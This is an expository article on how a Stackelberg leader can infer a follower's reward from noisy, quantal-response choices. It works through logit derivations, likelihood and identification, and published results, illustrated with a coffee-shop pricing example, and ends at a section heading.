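# Inferring a follower's reward from its actions under quantal response

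## What is the leader trying to infer, and what is quantal response?

In a leader–follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the leader announces a policy and keeps to it, and the follower sees the policy and responds. Often the leader does not know what the follower wants, so it tries to infer the follower's reward from the actions it sees. The reward is a number, for each situation and action, that measures how much the follower likes the result. Followers do not always take their best action, so the inference has to be statistical. Game theorists, machine-learning researchers and econometricians have all studied versions of this problem, mostly under different names.

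Suppose an online shop sells coffee beans. The shop is the leader, and its policy is a price list that charges $8 for a large bag and $5 for a small one. The follower is a regular buyer who each week takes a large bag, a small bag or nothing. The large bag is worth $10 to this buyer and the small one $6, so at these prices the three options have net values of $2, $1 and $0. The shop knows its prices and sees the purchases, but it doesn't know the $10 and $6 values and wants to infer them.

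### The model

Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, give the general form of the game. At each step the game is in a state s, which both players see. In the shop, the state could be whether the buyer holds a $1 coupon from last week. The leader takes an action a (the price it charges), the follower takes an action b (the purchase), and the game moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a,b). The leader receives a reward u(s,a,b), and the follower receives a different reward, r(s,a,b).

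The leader's policy π(a|s,b) can depend on the follower's action b, just as a price list sets a charge that depends on the bag. The follower's policy ν(b|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The follower values a reward one step away γ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The follower is myopic if γ = 0 and farsighted if γ is above 0.

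Once π is fixed, the follower has an ordinary one-person decision problem. Its reward for action b is the average over the leader's actions,

r^π(s,b) = Σₐ π(a|s,b) r(s,a,b),

and averaging P in the same way gives its transition probabilities P^π(s′|s,b). A change of policy can therefore alter both what the follower gets today and where it finds itself tomorrow.

At the end of play, the leader has a record of the states, both players' actions, its own rewards and the policy it announced, but not of the follower's rewards.

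### The logit formula

Quantal response is a rule for noisy choice. For a follower that looks only at the present step, the probability of action b is

ν(b|s) = exp(η r^π(s,b)) / Σ_b′ exp(η r^π(s,b′)).

The inverse temperature η sets how sharply choices follow values. With the coffee buyer's net values of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

| η | Large bag | Small bag | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
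| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

In every row, the cheaper mistake (a small bag, $1 worse than the best option) is more common than the more expensive one. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) treat this as the central feature of the approach, in which "better responses" replace best responses.

The value of η also affects how much the leader can learn. At η = 0 the buyer picks at random whatever the prices are, so its purchases carry no information about its tastes. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) says such a follower "completely ignores the leader's influence". At η = 5 the shop soon learns which bag the buyer likes best but hardly anything about by how much, because the buyer chooses a small bag only about once in 150 weeks. Some noise is useful because it shows how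 strong the preference is. At η = 1 the logarithm of 66.5/24.5 is 1.0, which matches the one-dollar gap between the two bags.

### Two ways to derive it

The exponential may look arbitrary. Two quite different accounts of the follower lead to it.

In one of them the follower likes variety in its own behaviour, or at any rate acts as if it did. It chooses a whole policy ν to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for randomness,

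Σ_b ν(b) r(b) + (1/η) H(ν), with H(ν) = −Σ_b ν(b) log ν(b).

H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. With η = 1, always buying the large bag scores 2 + 0 = 2, and an even three-way split scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The mixture in the middle row of the table scores 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, and no other mixture does better. Because the probabilities must sum to one, adding a little probability to any action must change the score by the same amount at the optimum. This means r(b) − (1/η)(log ν(b) + 1) is the same for every b. Solving for ν(b) gives a multiple of exp(η r(b)), which is the logit formula.

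In the other account the follower does not randomise at all. Each action carries an extra payoff ε(b), a shock that the follower sees and the observer does not, and the follower simply takes the action with the largest r(b) + ε(b). Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−ηx)). If the shock for b equals x, a rival b′ loses whenever its own shock falls below x + r(b) − r(b′). Multiply those probabilities over all the rivals, average over x, and substitute t = exp(−ηx). What remains is

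Pr(b) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t Σ_b′ exp(η(r(b′) − r(b)))) dt = 1 / Σ_b′ exp(η(r(b′) − r(b))),

the logit formula again. Here η is inversely proportional to the spread of the shocks, so a high η means that the observer is missing little.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which writes σ for 1/η, explains why the two accounts agree. If the shocks are shifted to have mean zero, the average shock on action b in the weeks when the follower picks it is −(1/η) log ν(b). Rare choices therefore need large shocks. The buyer takes the small bag 24.5% of the time, and in those weeks its shock averages 1.41. Averaged over all choices, these shocks come to (1/η) H(ν), so the entropy bonus is the part of the average payoff that comes from shocks the observer could not see.

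The same numbers can have different explanations, though. If quantal response describes limited attention or a taste for mixing, the buyer gives up a dollar of value in a week when it takes the small bag. If it describes hidden shocks, the small bag was the better purchase that week, perhaps because the cupboard was full, and the buyer made no mistake. A better-informed observer could in principle predict the hidden-shock buyer perfectly, but not the randomising buyer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, traced this division to a difference between psychologists, who took choice to be random in itself, and the economist Daniel McFadden, who took it to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know.

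We cannot tell from purchase records which account is right, because both assign every record the same probability. Rawat and Rust lean towards hidden shocks because they find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible reason, from Matějka and McKay, which is that entropy can represent the cost of gathering information about the options. That argument covers a single choice and does not extend easily to a sequence of choices.

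### When the follower plans ahead

A farsighted follower compares actions by their whole consequences. Its action value Q adds today's reward to the discounted value of the state that comes next, and its state value V is what the follower can expect from a state before it chooses:

Q(s,b) = r^π(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s,b) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/η) log Σ_b exp(η Q(s,b))

This pair is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation has a plain maximum over actions in the second line, and the log-sum-exp expression approaches that maximum as η grows. The choice rule keeps its form, with Q in place of the immediate reward:

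ν(b|s) = exp(η(Q(s,b) − V(s))).

The difference Q − V, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage, is never positive here, so the formula always yields a proper probability. In a game with a last step, the follower can compute Q and V backwards from the end. In a game without one, V appears on both sides of its equation, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Both derivations still hold under this extension, but the hidden-shock version requires new shocks at each step that are independent of earlier ones, an assumption Rawat and Rust call restrictive.

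Now suppose that each large bag comes with a coupon for $1 off any bag next week, that only two weeks remain, and that η = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the final week, a buyer without a coupon faces net values of 2 for the large bag, 1 for the small bag and 0 for buying nothing, so V = log(e² + e + 1) = 2.41. With a coupon, the values are 3, 2 and 0, and V = 3.35. In the first week, Q is therefore 2 + 0.9 × 3.35 = 5.01 for the large bag, 1 + 0.9 × 2.41 = 3.17 for the small bag and 0.9 × 2.41 = 2.17 for buying nothing. The buyer chooses the large bag 82% of the time, compared with 67% for a myopic buyer with the same tastes. A shop that wrongly assumed the buyer was myopic would conclude that the large bag is worth $2.85 more to the buyer than buying nothing, when the true figure is $2.

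### Likelihood and identification

The likelihood of a candidate reward is the probability it assigns to the actions the leader saw. Suppose the shop offers no coupons and sees a myopic buyer with η = 1 make five choices: large, large, small, large, nothing. The candidate with net values 2, 1 and 0 gives this sequence a probability of 0.665³ × 0.245 × 0.090, or about 0.0065. A candidate under which the buyer is indifferent between the three options gives it (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0041. The data favour the first candidate, though five choices are weak evidence. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which by the choice rule is the sum of η(Q − V) over the observed actions.

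Identification concerns what would be left to settle if the data never ran out. With endless purchases the shop would know every choice probability exactly, and the question is whether only one reward could have produced them. Generally the answer is no. Choice probabilities reveal differences between action values, since

log(ν(b|s)/ν(b′|s)) = η(Q(s,b) − Q(s,b′)),

and they reveal nothing about the common level. If the buyer enjoyed an extra $3 of pleasure every week whatever it did, no purchase would change. Nor would anything change if all rewards doubled and η halved, which is why the likelihood of Chen and colleagues takes η as known. Planning adds a larger family of indistinguishable rewards, through potential shaping.

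### Where the model came from

The oldest part of the model comes from psychology. Thurstone in the 1920s and Luce in 1959 wanted to explain why people asked which of two lights or sounds was stronger did not always give the same answer when the two were close. Luce's simplest rule made the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total intensity. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule fails for negative payoffs, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities when it should not. Payoffs of 2 and 1 give a 67% chance of choosing the better option, but payoffs of 12 and 11 give 52%. Making the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the payoffs fixes both problems.

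In the 1970s, McFadden derived the logit formula by assuming a population of utility-maximising people whose tastes are partly unseen, and applied it to how people travel. He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company's maintenance chief replaced engines extended the method to choices with future consequences and began the econometric field of dynamic discrete choice.

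Game theorists adopted the same formula in the 1990s. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) let every player respond noisily to every other. They defined equilibrium as a point where the players' beliefs match the resulting choice frequencies, and fitted the model to laboratory data by maximum likelihood. They extended it to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998).

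Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning as the task of extracting a reward from observed behaviour. They assumed that the agent behaved optimally, without noise. Later work in that literature added the entropy bonus and arrived at the equations that Rust had already written down for hidden shocks.

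### Why the leader wants the reward

The leader wants the policy π* that maximises its own expected reward, given that the follower will answer any policy π with the quantal response ν^π. The pair (π*, ν^π*) is a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. Only the follower's choices are noisy in this equilibrium, whereas every player's choices are noisy in McKelvey and Palfrey's.

In the shop example without coupons, suppose the buyer is myopic with η = 1, the large bag costs the shop $6 and the small one $4, and the small bag's price stays at $5. If the shop charges $8 for the large bag, it earns about $1.58 a week from this buyer. The best price is near $8.71, which earns $1.71. A perfectly rational buyer would choose the large bag at any price below $9 and be indifferent between the two bags at exactly $9. The classical theory needs a convention for such ties, and the usual one, the strong Stackelberg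 equilibrium, has the follower break them in the leader's favour. A quantal follower chooses tied options with equal probability, and the leader's payoff changes smoothly with its policy, so no convention is necessary.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove that a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium always exists in finite one-shot games, and that the leader's best payoff tends to the classical one as η goes to infinity. The second result requires that the leader can get arbitrarily close to the classical payoff with policies to which the follower has a single best response. In the shop, a price of $8.99 is such a policy. The leader's best payoff need not move steadily towards the limit as η grows. In their cybersecurity games, the leader did worst against a moderately noisy opponent, with η near 0.5.

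To find the $8.71, the shop had to know how the buyer would respond to prices it had never charged. A record of purchases at $8 shows that the buyer takes the large bag 67% of the time, but not what the buyer would do at $9. If the shop knows that the bags are worth $10 and $6 to the buyer, it can calculate that at $9 the buyer would take the large bag 42% of the time, the small bag 42% and nothing 16%. Likewise, knowing these values lets the shop predict the effect of ending the coupon scheme, which would cut the farsighted buyer's first-week purchases of the large bag from 82% to 67% with no change in prices or tastes.

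A shop that had already tried many prices could answer some of these questions by fitting a curve to its sales, without inferring its customers' reward. Rawat and Rust acknowledge this, but they give the Danish government as an example of a leader that could not do the same. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the rate, so past behaviour reveals little about how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the alternatives, so their forecasts depend on the accuracy of those estimates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

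## How is the reward estimated when the follower looks only at the immediate reward?

With a myopic follower, the leader can estimate the reward by a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for explaining choices among a few options. The calculation is easy, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how noisy the follower is and how much the leader varied its policy while collecting the data.

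### The likelihood and its curvature

Suppose the leader knows which features of an outcome could matter to the follower but not how much each one matters. It can then write the reward as r(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·θ, where φ is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For the coffee buyer, the features could be whether the purchase is a large bag and whether it is a small one. The weights are the $10 and $6 values, and the leader subtracts the known price.

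Averaging the features over the leader's actions under policy π gives φ^π(s,b). Say the leader has recorded T choices, and write φ_i(b) for the averaged features of action b on occasion i, when the follower chose b_i. The log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σ_i [ η φ_i(b_i)·θ − log Σ_b exp(η φ_i(b)·θ) ].

Its slope is

∇L(θ) = η Σ_i [ φ_i(b_i) − E_θ(φ_i) ],

where E_θ(φ_i) is the average of the features over the choices that a follower with weights θ would make. The slope is zero at the maximum, so the best estimate makes the predicted features match the observed ones. In the shop, this means that predicted sales of each bag equal actual sales.

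Differentiating again gives the curvature:

∇²L(θ) = −η² Σ_i Cov_θ(φ_i).

Cov_θ(φ_i) is the covariance matrix of the features under the follower's own choice probabilities. Variances are never negative, so L never curves upwards. It is therefore concave, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* proves this for followers that choose from a continuous range of actions. It also shows that concavity can fail if the reward is not linear in θ, because the second derivative then has an extra term that can outweigh the covariance.

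More than one set of weights can maximize the likelihood, even though the log-likelihood is concave. If changing the weights in some direction changes the reward of every available action by the same amount, the covariance in that direction is zero and the likelihood stays the same.

### How much one choice reveals

Now suppose a buyer with η = 2 chooses 100 times between a dark and a light roast at the same price, and takes the dark one 73 times. The only unknown is the difference Δ between the two rewards. The model gives the dark roast a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−ηΔ)), and matching this to the observed 73% gives

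Δ = (1/η) log(73/27) = 0.995/2 ≈ 0.50.

The curvature at this point is 100 × η²p(1−p) = 100 × 4 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 78.8. The standard error is one over the square root of the curvature, or about 0.11. So the shop estimates that the buyer prefers the dark roast by about 50 cents, give or take 11 cents.

Statisticians call η²p(1−p) the Fisher information in one choice. For a true difference of 0.5 it varies with η as follows:

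| η | Chance of the better action | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.79 | about 130 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.02 | about 5,500 |

The follower's actions reveal little about its reward when η is very small or very large, as with the coffee buyer. They are most informative near η = 4.8, where the follower takes the better action about 92% of the time.

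The bottom row makes Δ look easier to estimate for the nearly rational follower than it is. In 100 choices, this follower would almost certainly never take the worse action. The likelihood would then keep rising as Δ grew, so it would have no maximum. The leader could say with 95% confidence that Δ is at least 0.17, but it could give no upper limit. *Active Inverse Methods* and Chen and colleagues both restrict θ to a bounded set, which rules out infinite estimates.

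The leader sets the policy, so it does not have to wait for rare mistakes. If the shop charges 50 cents more for the dark roast, the buyer with η = 20 becomes indifferent, p falls to one half, and each choice carries 400 × 0.25 = 100 units of information instead of 0.02. To choose that price, however, the shop has to know roughly where the point of indifference lies, which is what it is trying to find out. In *Active Inverse Methods*, the leader therefore alternates between estimating θ from the responses so far and taking the action that would be most informative if that estimate were right. With several unknown weights, the information is a matrix, and the leader can maximise its trace, its determinant or its smallest eigenvalue. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimates converge to the true weights, and their errors become normally distributed, with a covariance equal to the inverse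 of the total information.

### How noisy people are

These calculations matter more because real people fall between almost random and almost perfect. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of η from earlier experiments with human players. The estimate was 7.6 in two studies of security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Estimates from other experiments, including those in McKelvey and Palfrey, were between 4 and 16.

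All these figures assume rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because η is measured per unit of reward, an η of 7.6 on this scale is 0.76 per dollar in a game whose rewards span $10. At 7.6, a person choosing between two actions takes the better one 68% of the time when their rewards differ by a tenth of the full range, and 98% of the time when they differ by half the range. A hundred choices would give an estimate of the smaller difference with a standard error of about 0.03, and of the larger one with a standard error of about 0.09. People in these experiments therefore chose noisily enough to reveal the sizes of their preferences within relatively few choices.

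A follower who has already seen the leader's policy has nothing to anticipate, so the leader can estimate the reward without computing an equilibrium. Estimation is harder in McKelvey and Palfrey's games, where every player has to anticipate the others' noise. The analyst of such a game usually has to compute an equilibrium for each candidate η before evaluating the likelihood. Bland and Turocy (2024) describe *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* as "the missing manual" for this kind of estimation.

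### How many policies the leader has to try

More data under the same policy does not always help. Suppose the shop puts a free gift in each large bag, either a mug or a pack of filters, and announces that the odds are 50:50. The buyer finds out which gift it is only after paying, and so responds to the average of the bag's value with a mug and its value with filters. Net values of $3 and $1 therefore fit the sales exactly as well as $2 and $2, even after a million sales. To predict sales with a mug in every bag, the shop has to try other odds.

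Wu and colleagues work out how many policies are enough in general. In their one-shot game the leader has m actions, the follower has n, and an unknown m × n table V holds the follower's payoffs. The leader commits to a list of probabilities x over its own actions. If y_j is the resulting probability that the follower takes action j, and V_j is column j of the table, then

log(y_j / y_k) = η x·(V_j − V_k).

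Each policy gives n − 1 independent equations of this kind, and the table contains m(n − 1) unknown differences. So if the leader can see the exact choice probabilities, m policies are enough, provided they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others. The number of policies does not depend on n, because the follower's noisy choices under each policy give information about all its actions at once.

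The follower's actions still don't determine the common level of the rewards in each state, but this is harmless when the follower is myopic. Adding an amount c(s) to every reward in state s multiplies every term of the logit formula by exp(ηc(s)), which cancels. It cancels under any policy the leader announces, so a leader with the wrong c(s) still predicts every response correctly. A bonus in one state also doesn't affect choices in another, because a myopic follower ignores which state comes next. The leader can therefore fix the level by convention, for example by making the rewards in each state average zero, though this would not be safe with a farsighted follower.

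In the game of Wu and colleagues, adding a bonus to the follower's reward for one of the leader's actions also leaves the follower's choices unchanged, because the leader acts without waiting for the follower and the bonus adds the same amount to every option the follower has. Chen and colleagues let the leader's action depend on the follower's, so only shifts that depend on the state alone are guaranteed to leave those choices unchanged. For example, if a shop gives mugs only with large bags, a customer who loves mugs will buy more large bags.

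### Why a perfectly rational follower is harder to learn from

A perfectly rational follower reveals only which action is best under the leader's current policy. To learn about another action, the leader has to find a policy that makes that action best, by searching for the boundaries between regions of its policy space. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of queries earlier algorithms need for this search grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

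Some payoffs never show up in the behaviour of a rational follower at all. Wu and colleagues give this example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays j₁ | Follower plays j₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays i₁ | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays i₂ | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The follower always does slightly worse with j₁ than with j₂. A rational follower never plays j₁, so against one the leader should choose i₂ and receive 1.1. But a follower with η = 8 plays j₁ 31% of the time, and the leader then loses about 30 on average with i₂ and gains about 32 with i₁. Wu and colleagues advise putting some probability on i₁, but a leader that is sure of the model should always play i₁ for any η below about 69. To work this out, the leader needs to know the follower's payoff from j₁, which it can infer from how often a noisy follower plays j₁ by mistake.

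### How many observations it takes

In practice the leader sees individual actions and has to estimate the probabilities from their frequencies. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, it takes

m log(mn/δ) / (ρ η² e²)

observed actions to recover the payoff table with an average error of e, after the best possible shift of levels, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any of its actions under the policies tried. The proof estimates each frequency to within a given percentage, and taking logarithms turns percentage errors into additive errors in the payoffs. The product ρη² has the same role as η²p(1−p) in the two-roast example. For a moderately noisy follower ρ is around 1/n, so the number of observations grows roughly in line with the number of cells in the table. For a nearly rational one ρ shrinks exponentially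 with η and the requirement explodes.

The method that achieves this bound, called PURE, has the leader play each of its m actions without randomising. In the gift example, a shop that gave mugs and filters at odds of 50:50 and then 80:20 would see the average value of the gift change by only 0.3 times the difference in value between them. Dividing by 0.3 to recover the difference would also magnify the error, so the shop would need about 11 times as many sales for the same precision as a shop that gave only mugs and then only filters. Wu and colleagues add two practical reasons for using PURE: followers may misjudge the odds of a randomised policy, and a platform or regulator may not be free to change its policy often.

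They also show that a good enough estimate of the table yields a nearly optimal policy against a perfectly rational follower. This result assumes that, for every follower action, some leader policy makes that action the best by a clear margin. No leader policy does this for j₁ in the table above, so the guarantee does not cover their opening example.

Wu and colleagues used simulated followers in their experiments because they had no access to the human data from security settings. Most of the games were 10 × 10 with η = 8, and results were averaged over five random games. PURE's error fell steadily with more observations for every η from 0.5 to 16, though more slowly when η was low and more erratically when it was high. With ten million observations, the error grew almost linearly with m and with n. For a fixed number of observations, their formula implies growth closer to the square root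 of m, although they present the growth they observed in m as exactly what their theorem predicts.

PURE's ten policies also did much better than the same number of observations spread over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random policies. Random mixtures of ten actions tend to resemble one another, which causes the same trouble as the 80:20 odds. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to having fewer observations of each random policy, but that is probably not the main reason, since the fit pools all the observations. A variant called PURE-Exp looks for policies to which the follower nearly always responds in the same way, and replaces each with an even blend of that policy and a random one. This helped when the follower was more rational, though PURE-Exp's performance also got worse as η rose further.

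### Three policies are enough in a security game

The leader needs fewer policies when it knows more about how its policy affects the follower. The coffee shop without gifts needs only one price list, because it knows that raising a price by a dollar lowers the buyer's reward by a dollar. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, studied an intermediate case in security games. The defender protects target t with probability p_t, and the attacker's reward for attacking it is w_t p_t + c_t, where w_t and c_t are unknown. (They set η to 1, which means measuring rewards in units of noise.) With n targets, there are 2n − 1 unknowns once the overall level of the rewards is fixed. Each defender policy gives n − 1 equations, so two policies fall one equation short and three are enough, however many targets there are.

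The three policies must differ enough that each target's protection changes from one policy to the next and the changes are not proportional across targets. The number of attacks needed per policy grows with the inverse square of how much the policies differ. If the estimated reward for every target is within ε of the truth, and ε is at most 1/4, the resulting policy gives the defender a payoff within 8ε of the best possible, where payoffs range from −1 to 1.

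In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks per policy were enough to predict every attack probability to within 0.02. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this realistic for wildlife protection, where each snare counts as an attack and rangers in some areas find more than a thousand a year. But three policies would need 6,000 attacks, which would take six years to collect at a thousand a year, and the poachers' preferences would have to stay the same during that time.

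They also used data from two experiments with human players, which had five defender policies per game. They fitted the model once to the three most different policies and once to the three most similar ones. The model fitted to the most different policies predicted the players' choices better in 19 of 22 games in one experiment and in 7 of 8 in the other. Each game had only 30 to 50 attacks and they ran no significance tests, but the pattern is consistent enough to support the advice to vary the policy.

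The leader in *Active Inverse Methods* eventually settles on a single most informative action, seemingly against this advice, and still learns which candidate reward is the follower's. This works because the paper assumes that any one of the leader's actions is enough to tell all the candidates apart. The assumption holds for the shop's price list but not for the gifts or the security game.

### What past policies allow the leader to predict

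Often the leader cannot choose its experiments and has to learn from the policies it has already used. For this case, Chen and colleagues keep every θ whose log-likelihood is within β of the maximum, rather than a single estimate. In the two-roast example, β = 1.92 would give the textbook 95% confidence interval, from 0.28 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues use a larger β, roughly proportional to the number of features d, so that the set contains the true weights with high probability even when the leader chose its later policies based on earlier responses.

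For any θ in this set, the error e = θ − θ* (where θ* is the true list of weights) satisfies

eᵀ Σ e ≤ constant × β/T,

where Σ is the average, over the T recorded choices, of the covariance of the features under the follower's true choice probabilities. Chen and colleagues call Σ the Hessian, or curvature, of the negative log-likelihood; strictly, the curvature per choice is η²Σ. The bound is tight in directions where the features of the available actions differed a lot and loose where they differed little. With 50:50 gifts, an error of +$1 on the mug and −$1 on the filters makes the left-hand side zero, so the data put no limit on it.

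Earlier analyses, such as that of Shah and colleagues in 2015, measured variation as if the follower picked its actions uniformly at random. Chen and colleagues show that this can worsen the guarantee by a factor that grows exponentially with η, because it gives full weight to actions the follower almost never takes.

The leader can also use the covariance to judge which predictions to trust. For a new policy, the error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most about η√(eᵀ Σ_new e), where Σ_new is the covariance of the features under that policy. So the predictions are good if the features varied under the old policies in the directions in which they vary under the new one. A record that includes every state and every action may still lack this variation. For example, the 50:50 shop has records of many mugs and filters, but it can't predict the effect of giving only mugs.

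A leader with a fixed record can allow for this by being pessimistic. For each policy, it finds the follower's reward in the confidence set that gives the leader the worst outcome, then picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's shortfall from its optimal reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, provided that the record covers the directions that matter under the optimal policy. This worst-case problem is hard to solve, so they also offer a method that needs less computation, which uses the maximum-likelihood estimate and penalizes policies that the record covers poorly.

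The constants in these theorems are very large. One term shrinks faster, as 1/T, but it is multiplied by exp(4ηB), where B limits how far the reward of any action can fall below the state value V. With η = 7.6 and B = 1, this factor is above 10¹³. The method that needs less computation also has an exponential factor in its leading term. The theorems therefore establish how the error falls as data accumulate, but they help little in deciding how many observations a real leader needs. The standard errors from the curvature are a better guide for that purpose.

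If the leader can still choose its policies, Chen and colleagues have it assume the reward in the confidence set most favourable to itself. Its total shortfall over T rounds then grows only as √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. In the gift example, the 50:50 record is consistent with a buyer who loves mugs. If such a buyer would be the most profitable, the shop puts a mug in every bag. Either sales rise as the shop hoped, or they disappoint and give it information that the old record lacked.

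## Why does the likelihood become hard when the follower plans ahead?

A farsighted follower's choice probabilities follow the same logit formula as a myopic one's, but with Q in place of the immediate reward. As a result, the leader can no longer compute these probabilities directly from a candidate reward, and the log-likelihood can lose the concavity that made estimation easy.

### A two-step example

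Suppose a follower with η = 1 and γ = 1 makes two choices, after which the game ends. It first goes either left (L), which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state x, or right (R), which gives 0 and leads to state y. In x, it has two actions that both give 0. In y, one action gives 2 and the other gives 0.

Working backwards with the soft Bellman equation gives

V(x) = log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.693

V(y) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127.

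V(x) is above zero even though every reward in x is zero, because V also counts the entropy bonus or, on the other reading, the hidden shocks. At the start, Q(L) = 1 + 0.693 = 1.693 and Q(R) = 0 + 2.127 = 2.127. The follower therefore goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^0.434) = 0.393. It usually gives up the immediate reward of 1 for the chance of a reward of 2 in y.

A leader that fits the myopic model treats the log-odds of the first choice, log(0.393/0.607) = −0.434, as the difference in immediate rewards. It infers that L's reward is 0.434 lower than R's, when it is actually 1 higher. More data would make the leader more confident in the wrong sign. The myopic model gets the second step right because no step follows it. In y, the follower takes the action with the higher reward 88% of the time, which gives the correct difference, log(0.881/0.119) = 2.

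The leader cannot detect the mistake from the recorded choices, because the myopic fit reproduces every choice frequency exactly. Rawat and Rust point out that such a fit always exists. For η = 1, the model matches any behaviour perfectly if the leader takes log ν(b|s) as the reward of action b in state s. They call this the "trivial estimator".

The myopic fit becomes inaccurate when the leader changes its policy. If the leader announces that R will now lead to x or y with equal probability, Q(R) falls to (0.693 + 2.127)/2 = 1.410, and the follower goes left with probability 0.570. The myopic fit still predicts 0.393 because no immediate reward has changed.

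| Leader's policy | Follower goes left | Myopic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R leads to y | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| R leads to x or y with equal chance | 57.0% | 39.3% |
| R leads to x | 73.1% | 39.3% |

A leader that had already tried the first two policies could see that the myopic model fits badly. The model has to predict the same share for both policies, so with equal amounts of data its best fit would be about 48% for each, which is clearly wrong for either.

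### How the likelihood responds to the reward

To fit the reward properly, the leader needs to know how the probability of an observed action changes with the weights θ. As before, the reward is r = φ·θ, and φ^π(s,b) is the average of the features over the leader's actions. Differentiating the two lines of the soft Bellman equation gives

∇V(s) = Σ_b ν(b|s) ∇Q(s,b)

∇Q(s,b) = φ^π(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s,b) ∇V(s′).

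Substituting each line into the other, again and again, turns ∇Q(s,b) into a running total:

F(s,b) = E[ φ^π(s₀,b₀) + γ φ^π(s₁,b₁) + γ² φ^π(s₂,b₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and b₀ = b.

F(s,b) is the discounted sum of features that the follower can expect if it takes b now and then continues with its policy ν. Since log ν(b|s) = η(Q(s,b) − V(s)), the slope is

∇ log ν(b|s) = η [ F(s,b) − Σ_b′ ν(b′|s) F(s,b′) ].

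*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the same result, which is the myopic formula with F in place of φ. It equals the expected future features after the observed action minus their average over all the actions the follower could have taken.

A change in θ also changes how the follower will behave later, but this adds no extra term. The follower's policy already maximizes its objective, including the entropy bonus, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on V. The bonus drops out of F for the same reason.

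In the example, let α be the reward for L and c the reward for the paying action in y, with true values 1 and 2. Going left yields one unit of the first feature and none of the second, so F(L) = (1, 0). Going right gives F(R) = (0, 0.881), because the follower takes the paying action in y 88% of the time. The average of F over the two actions is (0.393, 0.534). When the leader sees the follower go left, the slope is F(L) minus this average, or (0.607, −0.534), so a higher α or a lower c would make the observation more likely. In the myopic model, the second component of the slope would be zero.

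### One action reflects several rewards

The two numbers in that slope show why a single choice is hard to interpret. The first choice reveals only that

α + log 2 − log(1 + e^c) = −0.434.

The pairs α = −0.43 with c = 0, α = 1 with c = 2, and α = 1.92 with c = 3 all satisfy this equation. The follower may have gone right because L is unattractive or because y is attractive, and we can't tell which from the first choice alone.

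Choices in y can distinguish the three pairs, because the follower would take the paying action there 50%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on which pair is correct. The leader therefore has to use later choices to interpret earlier ones, and any error in its estimates from the later choices affects that interpretation. About 600 of 1,000 complete episodes pass through y, which lets the leader estimate c with a standard error of 0.13. The standard error of α is also about 0.13, compared with 0.065 if the leader had known c in advance.

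The common level of the rewards in a state, which the leader could fix by convention for a myopic follower, also matters now. Suppose both actions in y paid 1 more. The follower's choices in y would stay the same, but V(y) would rise by 1 and the share of followers going left would fall from 39% to 19%. (Some changes of level even cancel across steps, so that no choice in any state reveals them.)

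Chen and colleagues let the reward weights θ_h differ from step to step. With a myopic follower, the likelihood of the choices at step h depends only on θ_h, so the leader can run a separate regression for each step. With a farsighted follower, that likelihood also depends on the weights for every later step, so the leader can't estimate each step's weights independently.

### Each candidate reward needs its own plan

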